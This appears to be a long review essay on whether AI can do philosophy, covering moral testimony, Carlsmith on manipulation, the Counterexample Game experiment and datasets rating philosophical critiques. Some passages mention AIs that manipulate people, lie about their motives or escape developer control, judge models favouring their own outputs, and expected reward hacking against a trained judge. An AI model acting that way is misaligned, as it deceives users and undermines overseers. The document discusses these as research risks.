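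The first premise has a good deal of support, since many philosophers in the PhilPapers poll chose understanding as an aim of their field. The second is more doubtful. Wallace asked whether the value of Daniel Dennett's book on free will, *Elbow Room*, lies mostly in the process by which Dennett came to write it or in what it has done for readers, few of whom ever dealt with him in person. If the value lies mostly in the process, AI can't do philosophy, but if it lies mostly in the book's effect on readers, the question is whether an AI can write one as good. Wallace doubts that will happen soon, though without much confidence.

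Mitchell-Yellin replied that the value may differ for the author and the reader. An author might reasonably refuse help from AI because it would spoil the work for her, and a reader who doesn't care how she wrote it needn't disagree with her. Some readers do have a reason to care, though. As Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues, expert authorship is evidence that a text deserves their attention.

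Readers can gain understanding from arguments they didn't invent. Most people who understand why Gettier's cases are a problem read about them, checked the details and perhaps changed the story to see what would happen. They could do the same with a paper by an AI. A bare verdict, such as "justified true belief is not knowledge", gives them little understanding, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Readers may also think they have understood an argument when they haven't, as scientists may when they rely on AI. And someone who only read other people's arguments might never learn to construct one, which would be a loss even if the arguments were excellent.

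People also need answers to some conceptual questions for practical reasons. A hospital that has to allocate scarce organs needs a defensible idea of fairness this year. Its patients would rather have a good rule soon than a worse one that the hospital's committee worked out itself. The committee would still have to understand the rule well enough to defend it to a patient who lost out, but it wouldn't need to have invented it. There is much less reason to hurry on questions that people ask mainly because they want to understand, like the one about knowledge.

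Mitchell-Yellin's argument therefore counts against the claim that AI could take over the work without loss. It doesn't show that AI can't do good philosophy alone, and it allows for AI assistants that leave people the part of the work they learn from. One commenter describes something else that might be lost. An AI can probably give a fairly complete explanation of why rape is wrong, but the commenter thinks that someone who works it out, alone or in discussion, will also come to see women in vulnerable situations differently. The commenter offers no evidence for this, but the example suggests that understanding may matter more in ethics than in the theory of knowledge, because people have to act on their moral views.

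### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

Many philosophers see something odd in taking a moral view on trust. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), Alison Hills gives the example of someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. She can ask a friend whether animals suffer and believe the answer, or ask for advice and weigh it up. But if the friend just says that eating animals is wrong, and she gives up meat on the friend's word alone, she seems to have skipped something she should have done herself. The risk that the friend is mistaken doesn't explain why it seems important to make up her own mind, because she might be mistaken too.

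*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, a paper in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, uses a starker case from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa. Sam sees a child drowning in a lake. He thinks saving the child would be good, but it would ruin his expensive new suit, and he can't decide. He phones a friend he considers reliable. The friend tells him to save the child, and he does.

Sam now knows what he should do, but he may not understand why. Hills takes that kind of understanding to be a set of abilities. Applied to Sam, they are that he can

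1. follow someone else's explanation of why he should save the child;
2. explain it in his own words;
3. draw the conclusion from the reason, which is that a child's life matters far more than a suit;
4. draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason, for instance when an adult is drowning;
5. give the right reason when someone tells him the conclusion; and
6. give the right reason for a similar conclusion.

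The friend's instruction doesn't give Sam these abilities, because they take practice, as swimming does. If he sees an adult drowning next week, he may have to phone the friend again.

Hills thinks this affects how good Sam's action is. She starts from Kant's comparison of two shopkeepers who both give customers the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest. Only the first does the right thing for the right reasons, which is what makes an action morally worthy. A third shopkeeper might give the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he is responding to what he was told, not to what makes honest dealing right. On Hills's view, his action is right but not morally worthy.

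If Hills is right, it makes no difference whether the instruction comes from a friend or an AI, or how reliable the AI is. Someone who always did what an infallible AI recommended could do the right thing all their life without ever acting well in her sense.

Her critics have several replies. Sliwa thinks cases like Sam's mislead us because it is troubling that a grown man doesn't know whether to save a drowning child, even though there's nothing wrong with his asking. Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it. When the women he knows call a man sexist, he often can't see why, but Jones thinks he should take their word for it.

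Hills largely accepts this. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who knows he won't stop shouldn't try to imitate her. Similarly, people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. So trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal, but not always wrong. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post that criticises Hills, argues that ignoring reliable testimony might not even improve people's understanding.

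These replies are strong when a mistake would harm other people. The child is better off if Sam phones a friend than if he thinks for himself and decides to keep his suit dry. If an AI's moral judgement were clearly better than most people's, someone who ignored it to exercise his own understanding could be putting his moral improvement ahead of the people he might harm.

Language models usually give reasons with their verdicts, often at length, as when someone asks one whether to eat meat. Philosophers disagree about whether this removes the problem. Jones and Schroeter (2014) maintain that testimony can pass on knowledge of moral reasons, and that the hearer can then act for those reasons. Hills accepts the first point but rejects the second, because knowing what the reason is doesn't amount to understanding it. Someone could memorise "because animals suffer" and be unable to do anything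 else with it.

*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* takes a position between them, arguing that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding. Testimony is deferential when the hearer believes something because the speaker said so, and cooperative when the hearer's own background beliefs play a significant part in leading him to the new view. If the friend says "the child will die, and you can buy another suit", Sam already knows what death is and what suits are worth. He can use this knowledge to reach the conclusion himself, so he won't need to phone next week about the adult.

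An AI that gives reasons can therefore avoid the problem, but only if the person who hears them does some work. Hills's list suggests a way to check whether that person has understood. Suppose an AI persuades a man to stop eating pork by describing how pigs suffer in crowded sheds. Someone could then ask him, without the AI, about oysters, or about a pig that lived outdoors and died painlessly. If he can reach a view and explain how these cases differ from the first, he has understood the argument. If he has to go back to the AI each time, he was deferring to it, even though it gave him reasons. He also gets little practice if the AI answers every question at once, and would get more if it asked him about the oysters. If the AI's reasons were too complicated for him to follow, he could only defer or refuse.

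Hills's argument applies to moral conclusions, and perhaps to judgements of beauty, which some philosophers also doubt we should accept on trust. Accepting on trust that justified true belief isn't knowledge doesn't make anyone a worse person. Within ethics, the argument counts against handing over the work completely, since people would lose the chance to act from their own understanding. It doesn't show that an AI couldn't produce an excellent moral argument alone, and it supports using AI as an adviser, because Hills's virtuous person is glad to take advice and talk problems through.

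### Extending a concept to new cases

So far we have assumed that an AI's answer is right or wrong regardless of what people think of it. Carlsmith, who doubts that ethics has an objectively correct method, asks what AI should do if that isn't always true.

Carlsmith compares philosophy to the machine-learning problem of generalising out of distribution, where a model trained on one range of examples needs to behave sensibly on inputs unlike any of them. People have firm intuitions about what is honest in familiar cases, and these work rather like training examples. When an unfamiliar case comes up, they look for a new reflective equilibrium. They may want to reach it in their own way, even if other ways are equally reasonable and they can't say exactly what their method is. Carlsmith thinks teaching this method to an AI might be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching mathematics.

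It often matters little whether an AI gets a concept right. If it has an odd view about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, nobody is much worse off. Carlsmith gives manipulation as an example of a concept that does matter. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated people, but people have only a rough idea of what manipulation is. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it's unclear whether emotional rhetoric does.

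Advanced AIs would face much harder cases. Parents, teachers and advertisers try to influence people, but they can't predict the results very precisely. Carlsmith expects highly capable AIs to be far better at predicting and controlling how people respond to what they say. Suppose an AI is advising a woman about a risky operation, and it can tell that she will agree if it begins with the survival rate and refuse if it begins with the death rate. Both figures are accurate, and it has to begin somewhere. A human doctor could choose an order without knowing what difference it would make, but the AI can't. It is unclear which order, if either, respects her freedom to decide.

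Carlsmith gives three reasons why the AI may not be able to solve this problem by asking her, or some other human, what would count as manipulation. The situation may be too complicated to explain, for example if the AI is dealing with a million other programs at once. There may be no time. And the explanation may raise the same problem again. In the operation example, the AI might foresee that the woman will tell it to start with the survival rate if it describes its dilemma one way, and with the death rate if it describes it another way, so it would be choosing her answer by choosing how to ask.

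An AI that wants to avoid manipulating people must therefore extend the concept itself, in a way that people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith distinguishes the capability to reason as people would from the disposition to do so. An advanced AI would probably know how people would extend their ethics to the operation, but it might not care. He still thinks it could be worth teaching the capability earlier, so that weaker systems have it when people start to rely on them for safety research.

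An AI may not be disposed by default to reason as people do. Whether a new technology is safe depends on facts about what will happen, so even an alien species might reason about it much as we do, and an AI might learn to do so just by becoming good at prediction. But if human ethical reasoning depends on accidents of human psychology, an AI could become excellent at prediction without coming to reason about ethics as people do.

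Bentham's Bulldog replied that if the truth depends on human attitudes, AI should find it easier to discover, because it can study those attitudes. Carlsmith can agree, since the reply is only about capability. But the reply holds only if the attitudes already exist. The woman deciding about the operation may have no settled view that the AI could discover without influencing it. To tell which of her possible answers shows what she really thinks, the AI would have to know which way of asking was fair, which is again a question about manipulation. People's attitudes also differ, and might still differ after ideal reflection. Carlsmith says that whose philosophy an AI should follow is the same kind of question as whose values it should have, and he doesn't try to answer it.

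Dai thinks much more is needed, probably a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it works) that shows the right way to reflect on values so convincingly that everyone agrees. Carlsmith thinks people can take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, as they always have. He also thinks an AI's concept of honesty doesn't have to match the human one exactly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both behave honestly whenever it matters, and an AI whose idea was a little stranger might too. This seems right for ordinary cases, but Carlsmith admits that subtle cases require a closer match, and many cases of manipulation are subtle.

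He still sees a role for AI in philosophy. He suggests first building AIs that avoid dangerous behaviour, such as lying about their motives or escaping their developers' control, since it takes little philosophy to see that these are wrong. Those AIs could then help with the harder questions. Developers could train them on examples of people reasoning well about new cases they actually face, which he thinks would be more useful than most academic papers. Developers could also let AIs reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and see what they conclude.

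On this argument, then, AI should work alone or take over only if it reasons as people would want, not just well by some standard of its own. For most concepts, meeting this condition can wait until people have better tools and more capable AIs to help them. Carlsmith worries that it can't wait for the concept of manipulation, because the AIs that help with the research will probably already be able to manipulate the researchers. Even an AI that only assists a philosopher would have to meet the condition if it could foresee which way of putting an argument would persuade her.

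## Can AI improve a definition by finding counterexamples?

Philosophy graduate students sometimes play a game in which one defines a concept, another looks for a counterexample, and the first tries to repair the definition. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it for thousands of rounds. No person steered the models between rounds, so the experiment bears on whether AI can do conceptual analysis alone as well as whether it can help people do it.

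### How the models played

Drucker and Mahowald picked 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, including friend, game, expert, to lie and to forgive. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you".

In each round, one model instance (a separate run of a model) received the current definition and had to describe a realistic case that the definition would get wrong. Another instance then revised the definition to deal with the case, under instructions not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. The next round started from the revised definition.

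In the mixed chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. In the other chains, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, filled both roles for 10 rounds. There were 120 chains of each kind. Each instance received all the earlier rounds in half of the chains and only the current definition in the other half.

Opus 4.5 also judged the counterexamples. It was told to call one valid if the definition wrongly excluded the case (too narrow) or wrongly included it (too broad), and invalid if the definition already handled the case correctly or the case was confusing or unrealistic. Five people, the two authors and three philosophy graduate students, rated 60 of the counterexamples in the same way. These came from rounds 1, 3 and 5 of Opus chains without history, and the raters didn't know which round each came from.

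### The poker player and the children

Under one definition, a game is an activity done for fun. A model gave the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the game. Poker is still a game when he plays it, so the definition is too narrow. All five humans and Opus accepted this counterexample. It is a good one because it shows a flaw that extends beyond poker, which is that the definition wrongly depends on the player's mood.

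Another case was children's make-believe with no fixed rules, which a definition requiring rules would exclude. Opus accepted this counterexample on the grounds that developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all count such play as a game. Four of the five humans said it isn't a game, and the fifth thought it plausibly is. Opus's appeal to game theorists is weak, since they also call auctions and arms races games. But the human majority doesn't settle the question either. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games share no single set of features, only overlapping resemblances, while Bernard Suits later defended a definition. If Wittgenstein was right, there is no correct definition of "game" for the models to find.

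### Opus as a filter

Opus accepted 60% of the 60 counterexamples, and the humans accepted 32% on average. Five raters and 60 counterexamples make 300 pairs, which divide as follows:

| | Human accepted | Human rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

A human rater confirmed about 47% of what Opus accepted (84 of 180), and Opus accepted about 88% of what the humans accepted (84 of 96).

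Suppose a philosopher with average standards has 60 counterexamples like these to read. She would accept about 19 if she read them all. If Opus screens them first, she reads only 36 and accepts about 17. Screening cuts her reading by 40% and loses two or three cases she would have accepted, which is fairly worthwhile as long as she still reads the cases that get through. If she instead repaired her definition after every case that Opus accepted, more than half of the repairs would fix something she doesn't consider a fault.

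The 47% is better than it sounds, because the humans often disagreed with one another too. Pairs of humans gave the same verdict between 57% and 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of humans and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and each human. These agreement rates imply that a second human would accept only about 49% of the counterexamples a first had accepted. They also imply that a majority of the humans accepted 17 of the 60 counterexamples in this sample, and that the Opus filter kept all 17.

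Sixty is a small sample, though, and Opus had written all of these counterexamples itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judge models favoured their own outputs or those of related models. When a task has checkable answers, researchers can tell whether a judge is favouring a related model or correctly believes that model did better, but they can't tell with counterexamples. Having a related model check the judge may not help much. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a checker from the same family raised one judge's accuracy under authority bias only from 66.5% to 74%. A checker from another family did better on three of the four biases tested. Someone who uses one company's model to write counterexamples might therefore do better to filter them with another company's model.

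### Longer definitions that are no more accurate

The humans rated only early counterexamples, so the evidence about whole chains comes from Opus alone. In the mixed chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's accuracy ratings rose modestly for two rounds and then levelled off, while its conciseness ratings fell from 4.9 to 1.7 on a five-point scale. The share of counterexamples it rated valid fell from 48% to 9%.

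In the chains where Opus played both roles, the share fell from 69% for the first counterexample to between 17% and 30% for the sixth and later ones. Drucker and Mahowald treat all these rates as upper bounds because Opus accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as the humans did.

Over whole chains, Opus rated 36% of its own counterexamples valid, compared with 21% of those from the mixed chains. (Elsewhere the paper gives 17% and 18% for the two halves of the mixed chains, which doesn't fit the 21%, but the gap is large either way.) Opus probably did produce better counterexamples, but some of the gap may come from bias towards its own output.

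The accuracy ratings had stopped rising by the time the share of valid counterexamples fell, so the fall doesn't seem to reflect better definitions, which would be harder to attack. The definitions kept changing anyway because the attacking instance had to produce a case every time and the repairing instance had to respond to it, so a bad counterexample led to an unnecessary repair. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem. An AI reviewer found nearly all the defects that researchers had planted in argument diagrams, but it also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams, which a repair loop would have sent back for revision.

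Definitions of an expert may have been repaired needlessly. Only 23% of the counterexamples to them were valid, one of the lowest rates, yet the requirement that an expert understand principles, rather than just know a lot, was added and dropped about four times per chain. For definitions of forgiving, 52% of the counterexamples were valid, but nearly all of the chains kept the idea that forgiving means giving up resentment. So how often a definition changed doesn't seem to depend only on how many valid counterexamples it faced.

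Showing Opus the earlier rounds didn't help either. Its counterexamples were valid 35% of the time with the earlier rounds and 36% without them.

### Repairs that only add exceptions

Even when a counterexample was valid, the repairing model often just added exceptions to the definition, although its instructions forbade this.

One such repair would define a game as an activity done for fun, or poker played for a living. This covers the poker player but not a bored professional footballer. A better repair would define a game as an activity of a kind that people usually do for fun. This one change covers the poker player, the footballer and a teenager whose aunt makes him play Monopoly. It still wrongly includes sunbathing, but it reflects the lesson of the poker player, which is that a game doesn't stop being a game when a player stops enjoying it.

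The clause about poker resembles overfitting, in which a statistical model matches the data it was built on so closely that it does badly on new data. Williamson (2023) argues in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* that philosophers can make the same mistake. In *Heuristics* (2023), another draft chapter of the same book, he warns of "fool's counterexamples", which, like fool's gold, deceive people who trust their first impressions. *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* treats verdicts on cases as noisy evidence and concludes that we may have to disregard some of them for the sake of simplicity. The verdicts in the Counterexample Game were noisy, since two human raters disagreed about a third of the time, so a definition that fitted all of them would partly be fitting the noise.

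Sometimes, then, it is better to leave the definition alone, as Sosa does in the barn case. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, suggests that this may be true even of Gettier's cases. Accepting the usual verdict on them would mean replacing a simple and largely successful theory of knowledge with a complicated and disjunctive one, and he thinks it might be better to explain the verdict away. The models repairing definitions could not do this, so part of the clutter in their definitions may come from the rules they were given rather than from a lack of philosophical skill.

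*RuleChef* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a system in which a language model writes rules for picking out items in text and patches them when they fail. The system keeps a patch only if it holds up on examples the model couldn't see while writing it. Without that test, the patches drifted towards fitting only the failures the model had seen.

Definitions could go through a similar test. People would agree on verdicts for a few hundred cases and hide them from the model repairing the definition. A repair would be kept only if it got more of the hidden cases right. The clause about poker would probably fail, and the one about kinds of activity would have a good chance of passing. But people would have to supply the verdicts, so the model would no longer be working alone, and they might not agree on disputed cases such as make-believe.

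### Newer models and human players

Newer models have superseded all four that were tested, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models released in 2026. Newer models may do better, since Cooper and colleagues found that newer and higher-tier models generally came closer to an expert's ratings of philosophical arguments.

The closest test of later models uses definitions that already have an official wording. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a faulty version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. GPT-5.2 with reasoning rejected 96% of the faulty definitions but accepted only 33% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 63% of the faulty definitions but accepted 75% of the correct ones.

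These figures should be read with caution because the prompt that Ejaz and colleagues print asks whether a definition is correct without naming the term it defines, which may explain many of the wrong rejections. It's also unclear how the figures relate to Opus's leniency in the Counterexample Game, since Opus 4.5 agreed too readily there that a definition was faulty, and its successor made the opposite error here. Perhaps both models tended to accept whatever text they were judging.

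A more telling example from Ejaz and colleagues is standby redundancy, which the standard defines as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a primary element fails. They deleted the mention of a primary element, so that any failure would count. Both models accepted the shortened definition, and GPT-5.2 put the missing condition back in its own explanation. A model that fills in missing conditions like this will miss counterexamples, because finding them requires taking the definition literally.

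Drucker and Mahowald didn't have people play by the same rules, so their results can't show that models are worse at this than people. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared people with models on tasks with known answers. When people reconsidered their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions, their average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%. The accuracy of five models, most of them from 2024, barely changed. When the task was to guess a reviewer's score for a film from the text of the review, people improved and all five models got worse. Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for newer models in the GPT-5 series. The comparison is only suggestive, because neither the people nor the models received new information before revising, whereas a model repairing a definition in the Counterexample Game gets a counterexample, which is sometimes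 a good one.

People might not do well in fifty quick rounds of counterexamples and repairs either. Zagzebski made more progress than three decades of repairs to the definition of knowledge had, because she asked what the failed repairs had in common. In half of the chains, the models could also see every earlier failure, but they were told only to give the next counterexample or repair.

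## Can AI tell a good philosophical argument from a bad one?

Bentham's Bulldog proposed that each generation of AIs grade the next. This would depend on models that can judge philosophy well, and Opus 4.5 was too lenient a judge in the Counterexample Game.

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset to measure this ability. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics, AI safety and other fields. They adapted 168 of the positions from books and took many others from magazines, blogs, forums and students' coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, usually taking 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique.

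### Scoring a critique

The raters don't have to decide whether a position is true, only how much damage a critique does to it. They give seven scores between 0 and 1:

- centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false;
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims;
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true;
- clarity: how precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning;
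- dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument;
- single issue: whether it sticks to one objection; and
- overall: how good it is, all things considered.

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the proportion by which a critique should lower the confidence of someone who had found the position convincing. If the product is 0.25, that person should go from 100% confidence to 75%. Suppose someone argues that an AI with perfect memory could be dangerous, and a critic describes a harmless system that remembers everything. The critique has some strength because it refutes the claim that perfect memory always makes an AI dangerous. But the original position was only that such an AI could be dangerous, so the centrality and the product are both close to zero.

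Raters must also give no credit for strength to the observation that most philosophers reject the position, or to a point that anyone who held it would obviously have considered already. If the position is ambiguous, they must give the most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible:

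1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, since the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The first premise is about what someone thinks, and the second seems to be only about how reliable she is.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The word appears only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could ask her opinion and then accept premise 1. Three experts gave this critique a centrality score of 1, because the position would fail if premise 1 were a moral claim. Two of them gave it 0 for strength, and the third gave it 0.1.

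Another critique is that the "ought" is in premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. Nobody could establish it without first finding out, among other things, whether Bertie ought to marry Madeline. All three experts gave this critique a 1 for strength.

Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall. The critique fails because premise 1 describes a belief. Opus 4 noted in its written reasoning that the premise describes a belief, but then claimed that it "smuggles in normative content" and concluded that the critique almost completely refuted the position. A quick reader could easily make this mistake, because the objection in both critiques is that the argument is valid but a premise hides an "ought". Cooper and colleagues call this one of Opus 4's largest mistakes,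 but fairly typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that models reasoned more thoroughly, and avoided some of these failures, when the prompt included worked examples.

### How well models rank critiques

Cooper and colleagues mainly compare rankings, because two readers with the same opinion of a critique may score it differently, one giving it 0.6 and the other 0.4. For each pair of critiques of the same position, they check whether a model ranks the two in the same order as Emery Cooper, who supplied most of the ratings. If it does, there is no penalty. If it reverses her order, the penalty is the gap between her two overall scores, and if it rates the critiques equally, the penalty is half that gap. The model's error is the average penalty over all pairs for a position, averaged again over positions.

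Suppose she gives critiques A, B and C overall scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2.

| Pair | Gap between her scores | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | reversed | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.8 | same | 0 |
| B and C | 0.4 | same | 0 |

The model's error is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. A model that guessed at random would lose half of each gap on average, for an error of about 0.27. Weighting by the gap makes sense because a reversal matters less when the expert saw little difference between the critiques. If she had scored two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, the difference could easily be noise.

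Over 856 pairs, GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. The gaps between the top few models are too small to say which is best. The older GPT-4o had an error of 0.146. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, half the worst possible error of about 0.35, and GPT-5's error was about 23% of that maximum. Newer and larger models from the same company usually did better, while a few of the smallest did no better than chance.

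Extra reasoning made little difference. Ten comparisons pitted a model with trained "thinking" against the same or a closely matched model without it. The thinking version did slightly better in six, worse in three and the same in one. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. But their prompt told every model to think step by step, so they were comparing some reasoning with more of it. A later post, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, compares reasoning with almost none. In a small test, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it had to answer with just a number, so reasoning probably helps, at least for that model.

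Models were much worse at giving critiques the right absolute scores. By mean squared error, only a few leading models did better than someone who gave every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3. A philosopher using a model to filter objections might therefore do better to ask for the best three of ten than for every one that scores above 0.7.

### What agreement with experts can show

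To see how much room for improvement the models had, Cooper and colleagues compared them with other experts. They used a second measure of how far apart two sets of ratings are, where 0 means identical. It gives half the weight to the overall score and usually spreads the rest over the other scores. On the 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his ratings were 0.139 away from Emery Cooper's first ratings on average, and GPT-5's were 0.208 away. Comparisons with two other raters gave similar results, with GPT-5's ratings roughly 30% to 50% further from Cooper's than a colleague's were.

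The experts also tested how much discussion changed their ratings. Four of them independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of these. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their disagreements, under instructions not to change a rating just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, their ratings were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from the group's final average. Afterwards, they were between 0.058 and 0.069 away, while GPT-5's were 0.169 away.

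Some of this improvement didn't require discussion. Cooper had rechecked most of her ratings before she saw anyone else's, and this alone brought her from 0.123 to 0.077. Evidently, even careful people make quite a few mistakes when they rate an argument only once. Many of the large disagreements were about what a position or critique meant, and the raters could usually resolve them. They came to agree closely about the strength of one critique while holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, which is good evidence that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions.

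Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can. The critic imagines one person born without legs and another whose government removes their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call the first free to walk around and the second unfree. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, and three other experts gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A model that gave it 0.75 would be close to most of the experts but would lose marks if its rating were compared with Cooper's.

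This matters because Cooper supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the ranking of models uses only hers. A low error shows that a model judges arguments much as one careful researcher does. The other raters provide some reassurance, but three of them wrote the paper with her and may share her assumptions. Research on argument quality often has this weakness. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of such datasets, found that the datasets included too little information about who had rated the arguments and that the raters lacked social and demographic diversity.

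Expert agreement is a better substitute for ground truth in some cases than in others. In the Aunt Dahlia case, the experts can explain why the first critique fails, and any reader can check the explanation, so the number of experts who agree hardly matters. In the case about freedom, the critique relies on an intuition that some people have and others don't. If all four experts had shared it, their agreement would have looked just as impressive, but it would have been mostly evidence about their own intuitions.

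Scoring by agreement also can't identify a judge who is better than the experts. If a model found a real flaw that every rater had missed, its score would go down. The dataset could therefore help with the first step of the ladder, where people grade AIs, but not with later steps, where the AIs are supposed to be better judges than people.

### Fluent but bad critiques

A model might also do well without following the arguments. In the dataset, critiques by language models are more often weak, while the long ones that Cooper and colleagues wrote are almost always strong. A model could therefore get many ratings right by recognising the style. The raters didn't see where a critique came from, but they could often guess when a model had written it.

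*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to measure how much style affects a model's judgments. Before any training on the expert ratings, Qwen 3.6-27B gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of the human-written critiques rated that low. Fluent or confident writing may have inflated its scores. But the dataset's builders had deliberately included some model-written critiques that had received inflated or conflicting scores from judge models, so the model-written critiques in the dataset may be harder to judge than ordinary model writing.

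After training, Qwen gave none of these poor critiques such a high score. Its ranking error on critiques it hadn't seen also fell, closing about half the gap with Opus 4.8, and the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques. On Mandarin translations, two of the five trained versions did worse than the original model, though in a follow-up on one version, longer training cut the error by about half in both languages. Qwen had therefore learned more than particular wordings, but it could still have learned to favour some feature that rewording doesn't change, such as the use of a concrete example, whether or not the example works.

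The researchers' next step would be to train models to write critiques that this judge rates highly. They expect reward hacking to be a major problem, so a judge that ranks existing critiques fairly well could do much worse on critiques from a model trained to get high ratings from it.

### Newer models and other tests

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version of the dataset, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that the score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85. In August 2026 the best models were well below that, but Cooper and colleagues loosely expected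 them to start approaching it within about a year.

The index combines this score with two other tests. One consists of decision theory questions with known answers, and Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. The other checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for instance whether it ever considers "A and B" more probable than A alone. The consistency test doesn't require an expert's opinion about philosophy, since a model that breaks the rule must be wrong somewhere, but a model could pass and still be consistently wrong. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of 91. The other models tested included Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

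*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests models on legal philosophy with a benchmark called LePhilBench. Three people with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether it relied on the text of a law or on its purpose. Any two of them gave the same answer 69% of the time. Ten models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with one another. People and models also had trouble with many of the same questions. On whether an opinion favoured formal or substantive equality, for example, the humans agreed with one another 51% of the time, and the models agreed with them 48% of the time.

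In a second task, the models had to predict which side a judge had taken, using the facts of the case and a profile of the judge's legal philosophy but not the judge's name. Every case had one majority opinion and one dissent, so a model without the profile would be right half the time. With the profile, the models averaged 62%, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 71%. They could therefore recognise a judge's philosophy and, to some extent, work out what it implied. But Zheng and colleagues didn't ask them which opinion had the better argument, and a model could correctly label an opinion as textualist and still miss a bad inference in it.

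Tests on debates come closer to that question. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) reports that larger models often matched human ratings of individual speeches but were harsher than people, especially on weak speeches, whereas the untrained Qwen was too generous to weak critiques. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) tested models on ranking the arguments within a whole debate, where a later reply can undermine an earlier argument. The order of the arguments biased the rankings, and even larger models struggled. Philosophers face this harder task whenever they return to an old dispute, because they have to work out which objections still hold after the replies.

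## Philosophers who use AI, from literature searches to a published article

A philosopher can get help from a language model without trusting its judgement, as long as she checks what it gives her. She can check a list of papers quickly, but checking an objection takes some thought, and checking a whole draft may take nearly as much thought as writing one.

Max Noichl, a researcher at Utrecht, tried to measure how common such help is by testing a sample of 11,957 published papers with MELD, an open-source program that scores how closely a text resembles AI writing. In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), he estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He set the program's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. If that rate still holds,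 false alarms account for about one of the 12 percentage points.

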